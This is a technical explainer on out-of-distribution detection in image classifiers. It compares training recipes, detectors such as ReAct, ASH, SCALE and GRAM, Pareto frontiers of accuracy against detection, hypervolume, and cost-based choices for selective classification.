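They tested the 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, two of them near-OOD and three far-OOD. Two more contain handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, which Krumpl and colleagues call extreme-OOD, and the last contains synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor. These are some of the averages over all detectors and test sets:

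| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.62% |
| Images repainted in other styles | 60.22% | 84.65% |
| Standard | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier detects out-of-distribution inputs. MixUp and AugMix differ by less than 0.1 points in accuracy but by 5.6 points in AUROC. TorchVision 2 is the most accurate of all 56 models, yet its average AUROC is ten points below that of a model that mislabels 40% of the test images. Accuracy and detection can improve together, but only AugMix and a similar recipe called AutoAugment beat the standard model on both.

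Krumpl and colleagues summarize the pattern with Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of values. The correlation is 0.38 up to the standard model's accuracy and −0.082 above it. Over the whole range, the two trends nearly cancel, and the correlation is 0.04. FPR95 shows the same pattern with the signs reversed, because lower values are better.

### How much a correlation of −0.082 can show

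The figure of −0.082 looks negligible, although Krumpl and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001. Both figures come from pooling results for every combination of model, detector and type of OOD input. With 27 models at or above the standard accuracy, 21 detectors and four types of OOD input, there are 27 × 21 × 4 = 2,268 points. But each model has only one accuracy, which is repeated across 84 points. The standard p-value calculation treats those 84 points as independent, which makes the evidence look much stronger than 27 models can provide.

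But pooling makes the correlation itself look weaker, because AUROC varies so much between detectors and test sets that differences between models are hard to see. Ranking the 27 models by the average AUROC in Krumpl and colleagues' table gives a correlation with accuracy of about −0.58. Average detection therefore clearly gets worse as accuracy rises among these models, and the pooled correlation of −0.082 understates the strength of that trend.

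That still doesn't show that accuracy harms detection. The nine most accurate models all use "improved" recipes, which share many ingredients, so they count as far fewer than nine independent tests. The pooled correlation between accuracy and AUROC is not significant within the improved-recipe group or within the augmentation group. The evidence suggests that something in the improved recipes worsens detection while also raising accuracy.

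The rising part comes mostly from adversarial training. Among adversarially trained models, the pooled correlation is 0.38, the same as for the whole lower range, and no other group has a significant correlation. With the averages from the table, the correlation is 0.96 among the 15 adversarial models and 0.29 among the other 14 models below the standard accuracy, which are too few to distinguish 0.29 from zero. Stronger adversarial training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits, so accuracy and detection fall together. This pattern is of little use to an operator choosing among models with ordinary training.

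### How regularization changes the features

MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with label smoothing and other techniques. All of these are forms of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training set too closely.

Soft targets probably affect detection partly because they limit how far apart the logits grow. Ordinary training keeps inflating the logits, but if the target is 70% dog and 30% cat, the loss is lowest when the two logits differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a larger gap raises it. Label smoothing sets a looser limit. With 1,000 classes and a tenth of the target spread evenly over all of them, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. Scores such as the energy score depend on familiar images having high logits, and soft targets don't encourage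 high logits in the same way.

Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of four models. From the standard model to TorchVision 2, the total variance of the features fell to less than a quarter and their average length to about a third. The share of features close to zero rose about a hundredfold. ReAct depends on OOD images having more uneven features than ID images, and this difference gradually changed as well. The table gives FPR95 with iNaturalist as the OOD set:

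| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct detects better than the largest logit for the first three models but worse for TorchVision 2. When most features are near zero, the few large ones may carry most of the evidence for the correct class, and ReAct's ceiling on feature values would then remove what the detector needs. The study chose the ceiling separately for each model, so poor default settings don't explain the failure. Four models are too few to tell which change in the features matters, and TorchVision 2 combines too many techniques to attribute the failure to any one of them.

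These recipes also undermine the calibration argument. MixUp and label smoothing change the targets, so minimizing the loss no longer calibrates the network to the true labels. TorchVision 2 has an expected calibration error (roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 41.27%, compared with 3.62% for the standard model. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good detection. One of the improved recipes has a calibration error of 2.97% and an accuracy of 79.95%, but its average AUROC is 83.47%, more than five points below the standard model's.

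### Matching the detector to the model

In the table above, switching from the largest logit to ReAct lowers FPR95 by 14 points on the standard model and raises it by 11 points on TorchVision 2. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the detector depends on the model. Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
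|---|---|
| Type of OOD input | 34.22% |
| Interaction of model and detector | 21.05% |
| Model alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Other interactions | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The interaction between model and detector explains more of the variation than their separate effects added together, so pairing the model and detector that are each best on average may give a poor result. These shares of the variation depend on the models and test sets in the study. Without the near-OOD sets, where most detectors do badly, the type of OOD input explains only about 7% of the variation and the interaction about a third.

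Krumpl and colleagues use the term "specialists" for detectors that perform well on the standard model but vary greatly across recipes, such as ReAct and SCALE. Both rely on the typical size and pattern of the last features, which the newer recipes change. They call GRAM, a steadier method, a "generalist". It computes statistics of how features vary together at many layers of the network and measures how far an image departs from the values seen in training. Its average AUROC over the 56 models is only 1.74 points below its result on the standard model.

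GRAM isn't the better choice for every model. When Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors separately on each model, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15, and GRAM came second at 6.54. SCALE does better on many models, but its average rank doesn't show how badly it fails on the others. In a smaller check on four vision transformers, methods that reshape activations also lost much of their performance, while those that use distances or feature statistics held up fairly well.

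### Do detectors mostly find mistakes?

Another explanation for the link between accuracy and detection is that detectors partly just find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl and colleagues trace this idea to *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024), a study of classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. It found that accuracy and detection were positively correlated, almost entirely because of correctly classified ID inputs. Detectors separated those from OOD inputs but often confused misclassified ID inputs with OOD ones.

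AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD inputs, so it splits exactly by whether the classifier labelled the ID input correctly:

AUROC = a × AUROC_correct + (1 − a) × AUROC_wrong

Here a is ID accuracy. AUROC_correct compares OOD inputs with correctly labelled ID inputs, and AUROC_wrong compares them with mislabelled ones. Krumpl and colleagues report both for three detectors, averaged over their models and types of OOD input. The last column gives the AUROC for separating correct from mislabelled ID inputs, without any OOD inputs:

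| Detector | AUROC_correct | AUROC_wrong | Correct against mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The softmax score separates OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs much better than from misclassified ones. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and the AUROC for each comparison stays the same, the softmax score's overall AUROC rises by a tenth of the gap between the two, or 2.3 points. KNN, which scores an image by its distance from nearby training images in feature space, gains 0.5 points, and GRAM gains essentially nothing. So greater accuracy can improve the AUROC of a confidence-based score even if the model's ability to recognize new classes hasn't changed. This may help explain why the studies that relied on such scores found a positive link between accuracy and detection.

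The changing mix of correct and mislabelled inputs has too small an effect to explain the rising part of Krumpl and colleagues' results. Between the strongest adversarial training and the version with no attack, accuracy rises by about 21 points and average AUROC by about 18. The gap between the two partial AUROCs is roughly 10 points over all detectors, so the change in mix would account for only about 2 of those 18 points. Detection improves on both kinds of input, and models that do well on one tend to do well on the other (correlation 0.87). On the standard model, every detector also separated mislabelled ID inputs from OOD inputs better than chance, so none of them detects only classification errors.

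GRAM performs evenly, but its score doesn't indicate whether a label is right, so an operator who also wants to catch mislabelled inputs needs a second score. The softmax score catches some out-of-distribution inputs and some mislabelled ones.

### The effect of less training data

A more controlled way to vary accuracy is to train the same network, with the same recipe, on less data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) did this in *ICONIC-444*, using a dataset of over 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine. The images show small objects in 444 classes, mostly foods. They trained a ResNet18 to distinguish seven classes of almond products, first on about 9,400 images and then on fewer and fewer of them, while keeping the test images the same.

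Accuracy fell steadily as the training set shrank, and FPR95 averaged over all the detectors got worse. Detection worsened more for other foods (near-OOD) and for materials such as glass and stones (far-OOD) than for unrelated photographs and synthetic images, where it worsened only when very little training data remained. This makes sense if telling an almond from a peanut requires the same detailed features as telling two almond products apart, while a landscape can be detected without them. The experiment shows that more data can improve both accuracy and detection, but not that other ways of raising accuracy would also improve detection.

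The dataset also affects which detectors work. In the main ICONIC-444 tests, averaged over four tasks and two kinds of network, GRAM had an AUROC of 95.51%, compared with 82.94% for ReAct and 81.12% for the softmax score. The ID and OOD features had largely overlapping patterns, so there was little difference for ReAct to use. ReAct can therefore work poorly with a base model even when that model was trained without MixUp or CutMix.

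### Comparing models and modifying one

Correlations across models don't show what happens when someone modifies a single model. On a ResNet-50, ASH's best setting lowers accuracy by about one point and raises AUROC by nine, whereas someone relying on the near-perfect positive correlation among Vaze and colleagues' ResNets would have expected detection to get worse. The two results are compatible because a deeper network learns better features, while ASH only changes how the final layer uses existing ones. Similarly, the decline in detection among the most accurate of the 56 models is no reason to think that making a given model less accurate would improve its detection.

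Replacing the standard ResNet-50 with TorchVision 2 as the base model raises accuracy by 4.7 points but lowers AUROC, averaged over 21 detectors, by 14.7 points. An operator uses only one detector, though, and may lose much less with one that suits the new model. Krumpl and colleagues advise that the top methods in established benchmarks are usually reliable on models with standard training. For strongly regularized models, they recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, or testing detectors on the model itself. An operator who needs both the extra accuracy and a detector such as ReAct could also take labels from the more accurate network and detection scores from the standard one, at about twice the computation.

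## Drawing the frontier from measured results

An operator who tests several detectors on one base model gets an ID accuracy and a detection figure for each. The operator can rule out any detector if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining detectors form the Pareto frontier, and the operator has to decide how much accuracy to give up for better detection only when choosing among them.

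### Dominance, and a quick way to check for it

Write a for accuracy and d for a detection measure on which higher is better. System x dominates system y if

a_x ≥ a_y and d_x ≥ d_y, and at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

The frontier contains every system that no other system on the list dominates. FPR95 fits the same definition with d = −FPR95.

*A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition for classifiers that must be both accurate and fair to different groups of people. Its frontier is the best any classifier could do on a given data distribution with unlimited data and computing power. A frontier of measured results covers only the systems someone has tested, so one more test can change it.

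A short procedure finds the frontier:

1. Sort the systems by accuracy, highest first. If two have the same accuracy, put the better detector first.
2. Keep the first system and note its detection figure.
3. Go down the list. Keep a system if it detects better than every system above it, and drop it otherwise.

This works because every system higher on the list is at least as accurate, so a system is undominated only if it detects better than all of them. Two systems with identical figures don't dominate each other, so a scan that keeps one should keep both. With three or more measures, tracking a single running best isn't enough, and each system has to be compared with all those kept so far.

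The procedure needs an accuracy figure for every system, and some papers omit it. Zhang and colleagues leave the accuracy column blank for CIDER and NPOS, two methods that train a network without its final classifying layer, so readers can't place them on an accuracy-detection plot from the published table.

### The frontier of ReAct's thresholds

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at seven ceilings and with no clipping, taking the labels from the clipped features. The setting p is the percentage of ID feature values below the ceiling, so a lower p means more clipping. Here are their results, sorted by accuracy and ready for the scan:

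| Setting | Accuracy | AUROC | Best AUROC above it | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 99 | 75.12% | 90.45% | – | yes |
| No clipping | 75.08% | 86.17% | 90.45% | no |
| p = 95 | 74.76% | 92.39% | 90.45% | yes |
| p = 90 | 73.75% | 92.95% | 92.39% | yes |
| p = 85 | 72.91% | 92.05% | 92.95% | no |
| p = 80 | 71.93% | 89.54% | 92.95% | no |
| p = 65 | 67.14% | 74.14% | 92.95% | no |
| p = 10 | 1.22% | 57.55% | 92.95% | no |

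The frontier consists of p = 99, 95 and 90. From p = 99 down to p = 90, more clipping lowers accuracy but improves detection. Below p = 90, both get worse, so there is no reason to choose those settings. Measuring detection by FPR95 puts the same three settings on the frontier.

On a plot, the region these three points dominate has a staircase-shaped edge. Many papers join the points with lines instead, which suggests that every compromise on the line is achievable. For ReAct this is probably close to true, and running it with p = 92 would check it. But it isn't true in general. Tang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, pushing a classifier too far toward fairness can make its accuracy drop suddenly.

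### A gap of 20 images

The unmodified network misses the frontier because its accuracy is 0.04 points below that of p = 99. That is 20 images out of the 50,000 in the validation set. The standard error of an accuracy near 75% on that many images is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 points,

which is almost five times the gap. It would be tempting to conclude that the gap is pure noise, but this standard error answers a different question. It describes how much one accuracy would vary from one random set of 50,000 images to another. Both settings labelled the same images, so a set with many difficult photographs lowers both accuracies, and most of that variation cancels in the difference.

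A paired test takes this into account by looking only at images that exactly one of the two settings labels correctly. Let b be the number that only the clipped network gets right and c the number that only the unmodified network gets right. If the two were equally accurate on new images, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

would usually lie between −2 and 2. Here b − c is 20, but the table doesn't give b + c. If the counts were 60 and 40, z would be 2, which is borderline. With 210 and 190, z would be 1, and chance could easily explain the gap. Clipping only the top 1% of feature values probably changes few correct labels, so the first case may be nearer the truth. An operator who has saved the predictions of both networks can settle the matter in a minute.

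The answer hardly affects the choice, though, because clipping at p = 99 also raises AUROC by 4.28 points. If the unmodified network is really a few hundredths of a point more accurate, it belongs on the frontier, but very few operators would give up that much detection for such a small gain in accuracy. When two systems are this close on one measure, it makes sense to treat them as tied and compare them on the other.

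### The plot in the ASH paper

Djurisic and colleagues plotted accuracy against average AUROC for ASH and earlier methods, again on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and concluded that ASH sets a new Pareto frontier. These are four of the systems, with FPR95 added:

| System | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, unmodified network | 76.13% | 86.17% | 58.41% |
| ASH-S, 90% pruned | 74.98% | 95.12% | 22.80% |
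| ASH-B, 65% pruned | 74.12% | 95.06% | 22.73% |
| ReAct, p = 90 | 73.75% | 92.95% | 31.43% |

(ReAct's accuracy matches the figure in Sun and colleagues' table, where the unmodified network starts from 75.08% rather than 76.13%.)

When detection is measured by AUROC, the frontier consists of energy and ASH-S. ASH-S dominates ASH-B by 0.06 points of AUROC and 0.86 points of accuracy, and it dominates ReAct by larger margins. With FPR95, ASH-B is also on the frontier, because it accepts 0.07 points fewer OOD inputs than ASH-S. Both detection gaps between ASH-S and ASH-B are too small to be a good basis for choosing between them.

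Energy detects far worse than the other methods, but it stays at the accuracy end of this frontier because no method that lowers accuracy can dominate it, even with perfect detection. The new frontier in the plot therefore replaces only the detection end of the old one.

The plot also shows ASH at other pruning strengths. As pruning with ASH-S increases from 70% to 90%, AUROC rises from 93.33% to 95.12% while accuracy falls, so each of these settings is a compromise worth considering. Past 90%, both fall, and AUROC drops to 88.23% at 99% pruning. Every setting from 70% to 90% dominates ReAct, since none has an accuracy below 74.98% or an AUROC below 93.33%. This is better evidence for ASH than the single best setting would be, because it doesn't depend on picking one percentile.

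ASH-B's headline results use 65% pruning, which is a slightly odd choice. At 70%, its AUROC is 95.08% and its FPR95 is 22.39%, both a little better, and its accuracy also rises with pruning in this range. The 70% setting therefore dominates the 65% one, so the ASH-B point that was on the frontier when detection was measured by FPR95 drops off once the 70% setting is included.

### What the averages hide

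ASH-S and ASH-B look almost identical in detection, but only on average. FPR95 on each of the four OOD sets is quite different:

| OOD set | ReAct | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature) | 20.38% | 14.21% | 11.49% |
| SUN (scenes) | 24.20% | 22.08% | 27.98% |
| Places (scenes) | 33.85% | 33.45% | 39.78% |
| Textures | 47.30% | 21.17% | 11.93% |

ASH-B is about six points better on both sets of scenes, and ASH-S is nine points better on textures. The same pattern holds for AUROC. ASH-B had dropped out of consideration because of its average AUROC, but an operator who mainly expects unfamiliar scenes could reasonably choose either method. ASH-B detects those scenes better but loses 0.86 points of accuracy.

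ASH-S leads ReAct by more than two points in average AUROC but doesn't dominate it on scenes, which ReAct detects better. ASH-B dominates ReAct on all four sets. The claim that ASH is better than ReAct for every kind of OOD input tested therefore holds for ASH-B but not for ASH-S.

Treating each OOD set as a separate measure makes the frontier grow quickly. With enough measures, almost every system is best on at least one, so dominance rules out few or none. A reasonable compromise is to group the OOD sets by what the operator expects to encounter and average only within each group.

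### The same plot with two paths

All the accuracy differences in the ASH plot come from single-path use. If each system instead takes its label from the unedited features, they all have an accuracy of 76.13%, and only the best detector is undominated. By AUROC, that is ASH-S, at 95.12%. This version of ASH-S also dominates every point in the original plot, including energy.

Most of Sun and colleagues' thresholds drop off the frontier in the same way. With the original labels, all settings have an accuracy of 75.08%, so p = 90 stays on the frontier as the best detector. The only other point on it is the single-path version of p = 99, which classifies 20 more images correctly.

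Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses this two-path reading throughout, so claims about the frontier concern only detection, and each new best detector replaces the previous one on the frontier. For example, *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC 1.03 points higher than SCALE's and an FPR95 4.91 points lower. With those figures, SCALE drops off the two-path frontier.

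Computation can be a further axis. Energy needs no second path, and for ASH the second path adds about 0.05%:

| System | Accuracy | AUROC | Extra computation for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.13% | 86.17% | none |
| ASH-S, single-path | 74.98% | 95.12% | none |
| ASH-S, two-path | 76.13% | 95.12% | about 0.05% |

All three are now undominated. Adding an axis can remove a system from the frontier only by breaking an exact tie on the other measures, so in practice it nearly always enlarges the frontier. The single-path version is still a less sensible choice, because it loses 1.15 points of accuracy and saves almost no computation.

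Setting accuracy aside, a trade-off can also appear between near-OOD and far-OOD detection. On Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, KNN has the best near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc methods, 90.64%, and a far-OOD AUROC of 92.96%. ViM, which adds an artificial class for the part of an input's features that the main directions of the training features don't explain, reaches 88.68% and 93.48%, so neither method dominates the other. ASH is far from this frontier, at 75.27% and 78.49%, and the plain softmax score beats it on both. On ImageNet-1K in the same benchmark, however, ASH leads the post-hoc methods on both near-OOD and far-OOD, so a frontier drawn for one network and dataset is a poor guide to the frontier for another. Guglielmo and Masana attribute such reversals to differences in how the activations are distributed.

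### Should the plot be limited to a single path?

Djurisic and colleagues want one pipeline to handle both classification and detection, and the single-path plot is the right one for that purpose. It shows how much each edit disturbs the classifier, which is useful to know if another program also reads the edited probabilities, or if a vendor has compiled the network to give only one set of outputs. The restriction to a single path also matters more for edits early in the network, where a second path takes a lot of extra computation.

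The case for excluding the second path is weak for ReAct, DICE and ASH in its usual position, because that path adds almost no computation. A plot that leaves it out makes the trade-off between accuracy and detection look more severe than it is.

The plot is also inconsistent about its restriction. It places ODIN at the full 76.13% because ODIN modifies neither the network nor the features. But ODIN scores an altered copy of the image and labels the original, which is two-path use. ReAct, DICE and ASH could keep their full accuracy the same way, so a consistent plot would either move them to 76.13% or give ODIN the accuracy of the labels it assigns to altered images.

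Placing ODIN at full accuracy also changes the FPR95 frontier. ODIN's FPR95 in the same comparison is 56.48%, better than energy's 58.41%, so it replaces energy at the high-accuracy end.

It seems best to make the two-path plot the default for edits at the end of the network and report single-path results as extra information. For methods that retrain the classifier, the accuracy differences are real on either plot.

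### Three kinds of improvement

"A new Pareto frontier" can mean at least three things:

- The new system is undominated, but it dominates nothing on the old frontier. It adds an option.
- It dominates some of the old frontier but not all of it. Part of the frontier has moved.
- For every system on the old frontier, some new system dominates it. The whole frontier has moved, and nobody has a reason to keep an old system, at least on these measures.

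ASH, on its own plot, is an example of a partly moved frontier. SCALE moves the whole of it. Xu and colleagues compared SCALE on ImageNet with six scores that leave the labels alone and with ReAct and ASH-S, all single-path:

| System | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the six label-preserving scores | 76.18% | 77.14% | 89.77% |
| ReAct | 75.58% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
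| ASH-S | 75.51% | 79.63% | 96.47% |
| SCALE | 76.18% | 81.36% | 96.53% |

The first row takes the best score separately for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Before SCALE, the first three rows were all on the frontier. SCALE ties the best accuracy and has the best detection in both columns, so it dominates all three. It also has the lowest FPR95 in the comparison for both kinds of input.

On a two-path plot, ASH-S would move up to 76.18% accuracy. SCALE would still dominate it, by 1.73 points of AUROC on near-OOD inputs but only 0.06 on far-OOD ones. SCALE's near-OOD gain is therefore a real improvement in detection, but its far-OOD advance is almost entirely in accuracy, which a second path would have provided anyway.

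Xu and colleagues' training method, ISH, gives a more mixed result. It fine-tunes a trained network for ten more passes over the data and changes only how the final layer's weights update. Images with a high SCALE factor, which look most typical of the training data, count for more. All of the networks below use SCALE as the detector:

| Training | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
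| AugMix | 77.64% | 83.55% | 95.99% |
| RegMixup | 76.88% | 80.85% | 95.94% |
| Standard, ten extra passes | 76.84% | 82.67% | 96.24% |
| ISH | 76.74% | 84.01% | 96.79% |
| Standard | 76.13% | 81.36% | 96.53% |

Before ISH, AugMix dominated all the other networks on near-OOD inputs. ISH detects slightly better than AugMix but is 0.9 points less accurate, so it joins AugMix on the frontier. On far-OOD inputs, the old frontier consisted of AugMix, the standard network with extra passes, and the standard network. ISH dominates only the standard network, so it replaces that network on the frontier and the other two remain.

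The row with ten extra passes is a control for training time. Ordinary training for the same time raises near-OOD AUROC by 1.31 points, about half of the 2.65 points that ISH gains over the standard network. Without that row, readers would probably credit the whole gain to ISH.

A better base model can move the frontier further than a new detector can. Zhang and colleagues ran three detectors on networks from seven training recipes. ASH on the AugMix network dominated the other 20 combinations, with an accuracy of 77.63% and AUROCs of 82.16% (near-OOD) and 96.05% (far-OOD). Its accuracy was 1.45 points higher than that of ASH on the standard network, and its near-OOD AUROC was 3.99 points higher. A frontier for post-hoc methods on one network therefore applies only to that network, and an operator who can change the network may do better than any point on it.

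### Summing up a frontier in one number

In most comparisons of two frontiers, neither dominates the other throughout. Hypervolume can still rank them by reducing each to a single number. With two measures, this number is the area of the region the frontier dominates, bounded by a reference point that is worse on both measures than the systems of interest.

Take the three ReAct settings and a reference of 73% accuracy and 86% AUROC. The area splits into three strips, one for each step of the staircase:

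- From an AUROC of 86 up to 90.45, the most accurate setting is p = 99, so the strip has an area of (75.12 − 73) × 4.45 = 9.434.
- From 90.45 to 92.39, it is p = 95: (74.76 − 73) × 1.94 = 3.414.
- From 92.39 to 92.95, only p = 90 remains: (73.75 − 73) × 0.56 = 0.420.

The total is about 13.27. If one frontier dominates another throughout, its hypervolume is larger for any reference point below both. The reverse doesn't hold, because a larger hypervolume may come from a big gain in one region that outweighs a loss in another.

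The choice of reference point affects the result a great deal. Removing one setting at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Setting removed | Area lost, reference (73, 86) | Area lost, reference (70, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 99 | 1.60 | 3.76 |
| p = 95 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| p = 90 | 0.42 | 2.10 |

With the first reference, p = 95 contributes most, and with the second it contributes least. Moving the reference away increases the contributions of the frontier's two end points but doesn't change the middle point's. Moving the reference can also reverse which of two points covers more area on its own. With the reference at (73, 86), p = 99 covers 9.43 and p = 90 covers 5.21. With it at (60, 90), p = 99 covers 6.80 and p = 90 covers 40.56.

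Hypervolume can also give almost no weight to a system that some operators need. On a frontier of energy and single-path ASH-S, with the reference at (73, 86), energy adds only 0.20 to a total of 18.25, because its AUROC is barely above the reference. Yet an operator who has only one path and can't accept any wrong labels from the detector would have to choose energy. A sensible reference is the lowest accuracy and detection that the operator would accept, fixed before anyone sees the results.

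### Choosing a point, and what a weighted sum misses

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024) reports that adding its score to methods that lower accuracy can reduce the drop in accuracy. It calls its CIFAR result an "ideal equilibrium" on the Pareto front, but which point on the front is best depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up for better detection.

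The simplest way to express that judgment is a weighted sum, AUROC + w × accuracy, where w is the number of AUROC points that one point of accuracy is worth. This always picks a point on the frontier if w is positive, but there may be points that it never picks. Djurisic and colleagues' tests of ASH at different places in the network contain an example. These four are the undominated ones:

| System | Accuracy | AUROC | Chosen when w is |
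|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.13% | 86.17% | above 19.8 |
| ASH-S, fourth block | 75.83% | 92.11% | between 3.5 and 19.8 |
| ASH-B, fourth block | 75.70% | 92.37% | never |
| ASH-S, last features | 74.98% | 95.12% | below 3.5 |

ASH-B beats ASH-S applied at the fourth block only if w is below 2, and beats ASH-S applied at the last features only if w is above 3.8. No weight meets both conditions, because ASH-B lies just below the straight line between these two neighbours, which makes the frontier non-convex. Tang and colleagues note that the frontier between accuracy and fairness may also be non-convex, contrary to a common assumption in that field.

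Setting a limit on one measure and optimizing the other finds the frontier points that weighting the two measures misses. An operator who asks for the best AUROC with an accuracy of at least 75.6% gets ASH-B. A limit is also often easier to choose than weights, since people tend to know what accuracy their application needs and rarely know how much accuracy they would give up for a point of AUROC.

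Overlooking ASH-B here would do little harm. An operator who measures detection by FPR95 could do better than ASH-B by choosing at random between its neighbours for each image, using the last features 15% of the time and the fourth block otherwise. Accuracy would average 75.70%, the same as ASH-B's, and FPR95 would be about 32.9% instead of 33.7%. But few would want a system that might treat the same photograph differently each time, and this method doesn't work for AUROC, which would compare scores from two different scales.

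Pruning the last features more lightly is a better alternative. At 65% pruning, ASH-S has an accuracy of 76.01%, and its AUROC should be around 92.8%, judging by the trend at nearby settings. With that AUROC, it would dominate both fourth-block systems and remove the dent in the frontier.

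## Scoring the whole system when known and unknown inputs arrive together

Energy and single-path ASH-S are both on the frontier for the ResNet-50, so the plot gives no reason to prefer either. ASH-S mislabels more of the familiar inputs, which usually make up most of the traffic, and its better detection helps only when an input is unfamiliar. The choice depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

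### Adding up the costs

A system that rejects some inputs can make three kinds of mistake. It can accept an ID input and label it wrongly, accept an OOD input, or reject an ID input that it would have labelled correctly. Call the costs of these mistakes c_w, c_o and c_r. Let π be the share of OOD inputs in the traffic, a the ID accuracy, t the share of ID inputs accepted, and f the share of OOD inputs accepted. If the detector rejects correct and mislabelled ID inputs equally often, the expected cost per input is

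(1 − π) × [c_w t (1 − a) + c_r (1 − t) a] + π c_o f

Energy has an accuracy of 76.13% and an FPR95 of 58.41%, and ASH-S has 74.98% and 22.80%. With t at 95%, they make this many mistakes per 10,000 inputs:

| OOD share | Detector | Wrong labels accepted | OOD inputs accepted | Good inputs rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Energy | 2,245 | 58 | 377 | 2,680 |
| 1% | ASH-S | 2,353 | 23 | 371 | 2,747 |
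| 5% | Energy | 2,154 | 292 | 362 | 2,808 |
| 5% | ASH-S | 2,258 | 114 | 356 | 2,728 |

Energy makes fewer mistakes when 1% of inputs are OOD, and ASH-S makes fewer when 5% are. Setting the two expected costs equal gives the break-even share:

π / (1 − π) = Δa × (t c_w − (1 − t) c_r) / (c_o Δf)

Here Δa is energy's advantage in accuracy, 0.0115, and Δf is the difference in the fraction of OOD inputs accepted, 0.3561. If a wrong label and an accepted OOD input carry the same penalty and rejections carry none, the right-hand side is 0.0307, so ASH-S scores better once OOD inputs exceed about 3.0% of traffic.

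Applying the same penalty to each rejected ID input that was correctly classified lowers the break-even share to 2.8%, because the formula no longer applies that penalty when ASH-S makes the label wrong and then rejects the input. If the operator instead penalizes every rejected ID input equally, the break-even share returns to 3.0%, since both detectors reject 5% of ID inputs.

Unequal costs move the break-even share a long way. With free rejections, it depends only on how the cost of an accepted OOD input compares with the cost of a wrong label:

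| Cost of an accepted OOD input | ASH-S wins above an OOD share of |
|---|---|
| 10 times that of a wrong label | 0.3% |
| the same | 3.0% |
| one-tenth of it | 23.5% |

A driving system that might treat an unknown obstacle as open road would be near the top of this table, while a photo album that puts an unusual picture in the wrong category would be near the bottom.

The OOD share is usually the hardest number to get. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that practitioners can decide how serious each kind of error is but will probably know very little about the share. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest estimating it from a deployed system's logged data. An estimate of 1% to 5% still wouldn't settle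 the choice between energy and ASH-S when the errors are equally serious.

In two-path use, ASH-S takes its labels from the unedited features, so Δa and the break-even share are both zero. ASH-S then has a lower total error penalty than energy whenever any OOD inputs arrive, however the two kinds of error are weighted. At an OOD share of 5%, it accepts 178 fewer OOD inputs per 10,000 than energy does and makes the same number of mistakes on ID inputs.

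Mislabelled inputs tend to score lower, so rejection isn't independent of correctness. The calculations above assume that it is, and the break-even share is quite sensitive to that assumption. If ASH-S accepted five percentage points fewer of the mislabelled inputs than energy does, it would prevent about 125 wrong labels per 10,000 ID inputs. That is more than the 109 its lower accuracy adds, so ASH-S would be better at any OOD share. If it accepted five points more of them, the break-even share would rise to about 6%. An operator with labelled ID data can count the accepted wrong labels directly and use them in the formula in place of t(1 − a).

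### Coverage and selective risk

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Its two basic measures are *coverage*, the share of inputs the system accepts, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those it accepts. When OOD inputs are present, every accepted one counts as an error. For the example with 5% OOD inputs:

| System | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
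| Energy | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| ASH-S, single-path | 91.4% | 26.0% |
| ASH-S, two-path | 91.4% | 24.8% |

A system can lower its selective risk by rejecting almost every input, so a report of selective risk should also give coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. That average includes levels of coverage that no operator would accept.

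Xia and Bouganis assign a loss of β to each accepted ID input that the classifier mislabels and a loss of 1 − β to each accepted OOD input. They call the task of keeping this weighted risk low *selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data* (SCOD). A SCOD system should accept the ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly and reject everything else.

### The open-set classification rate

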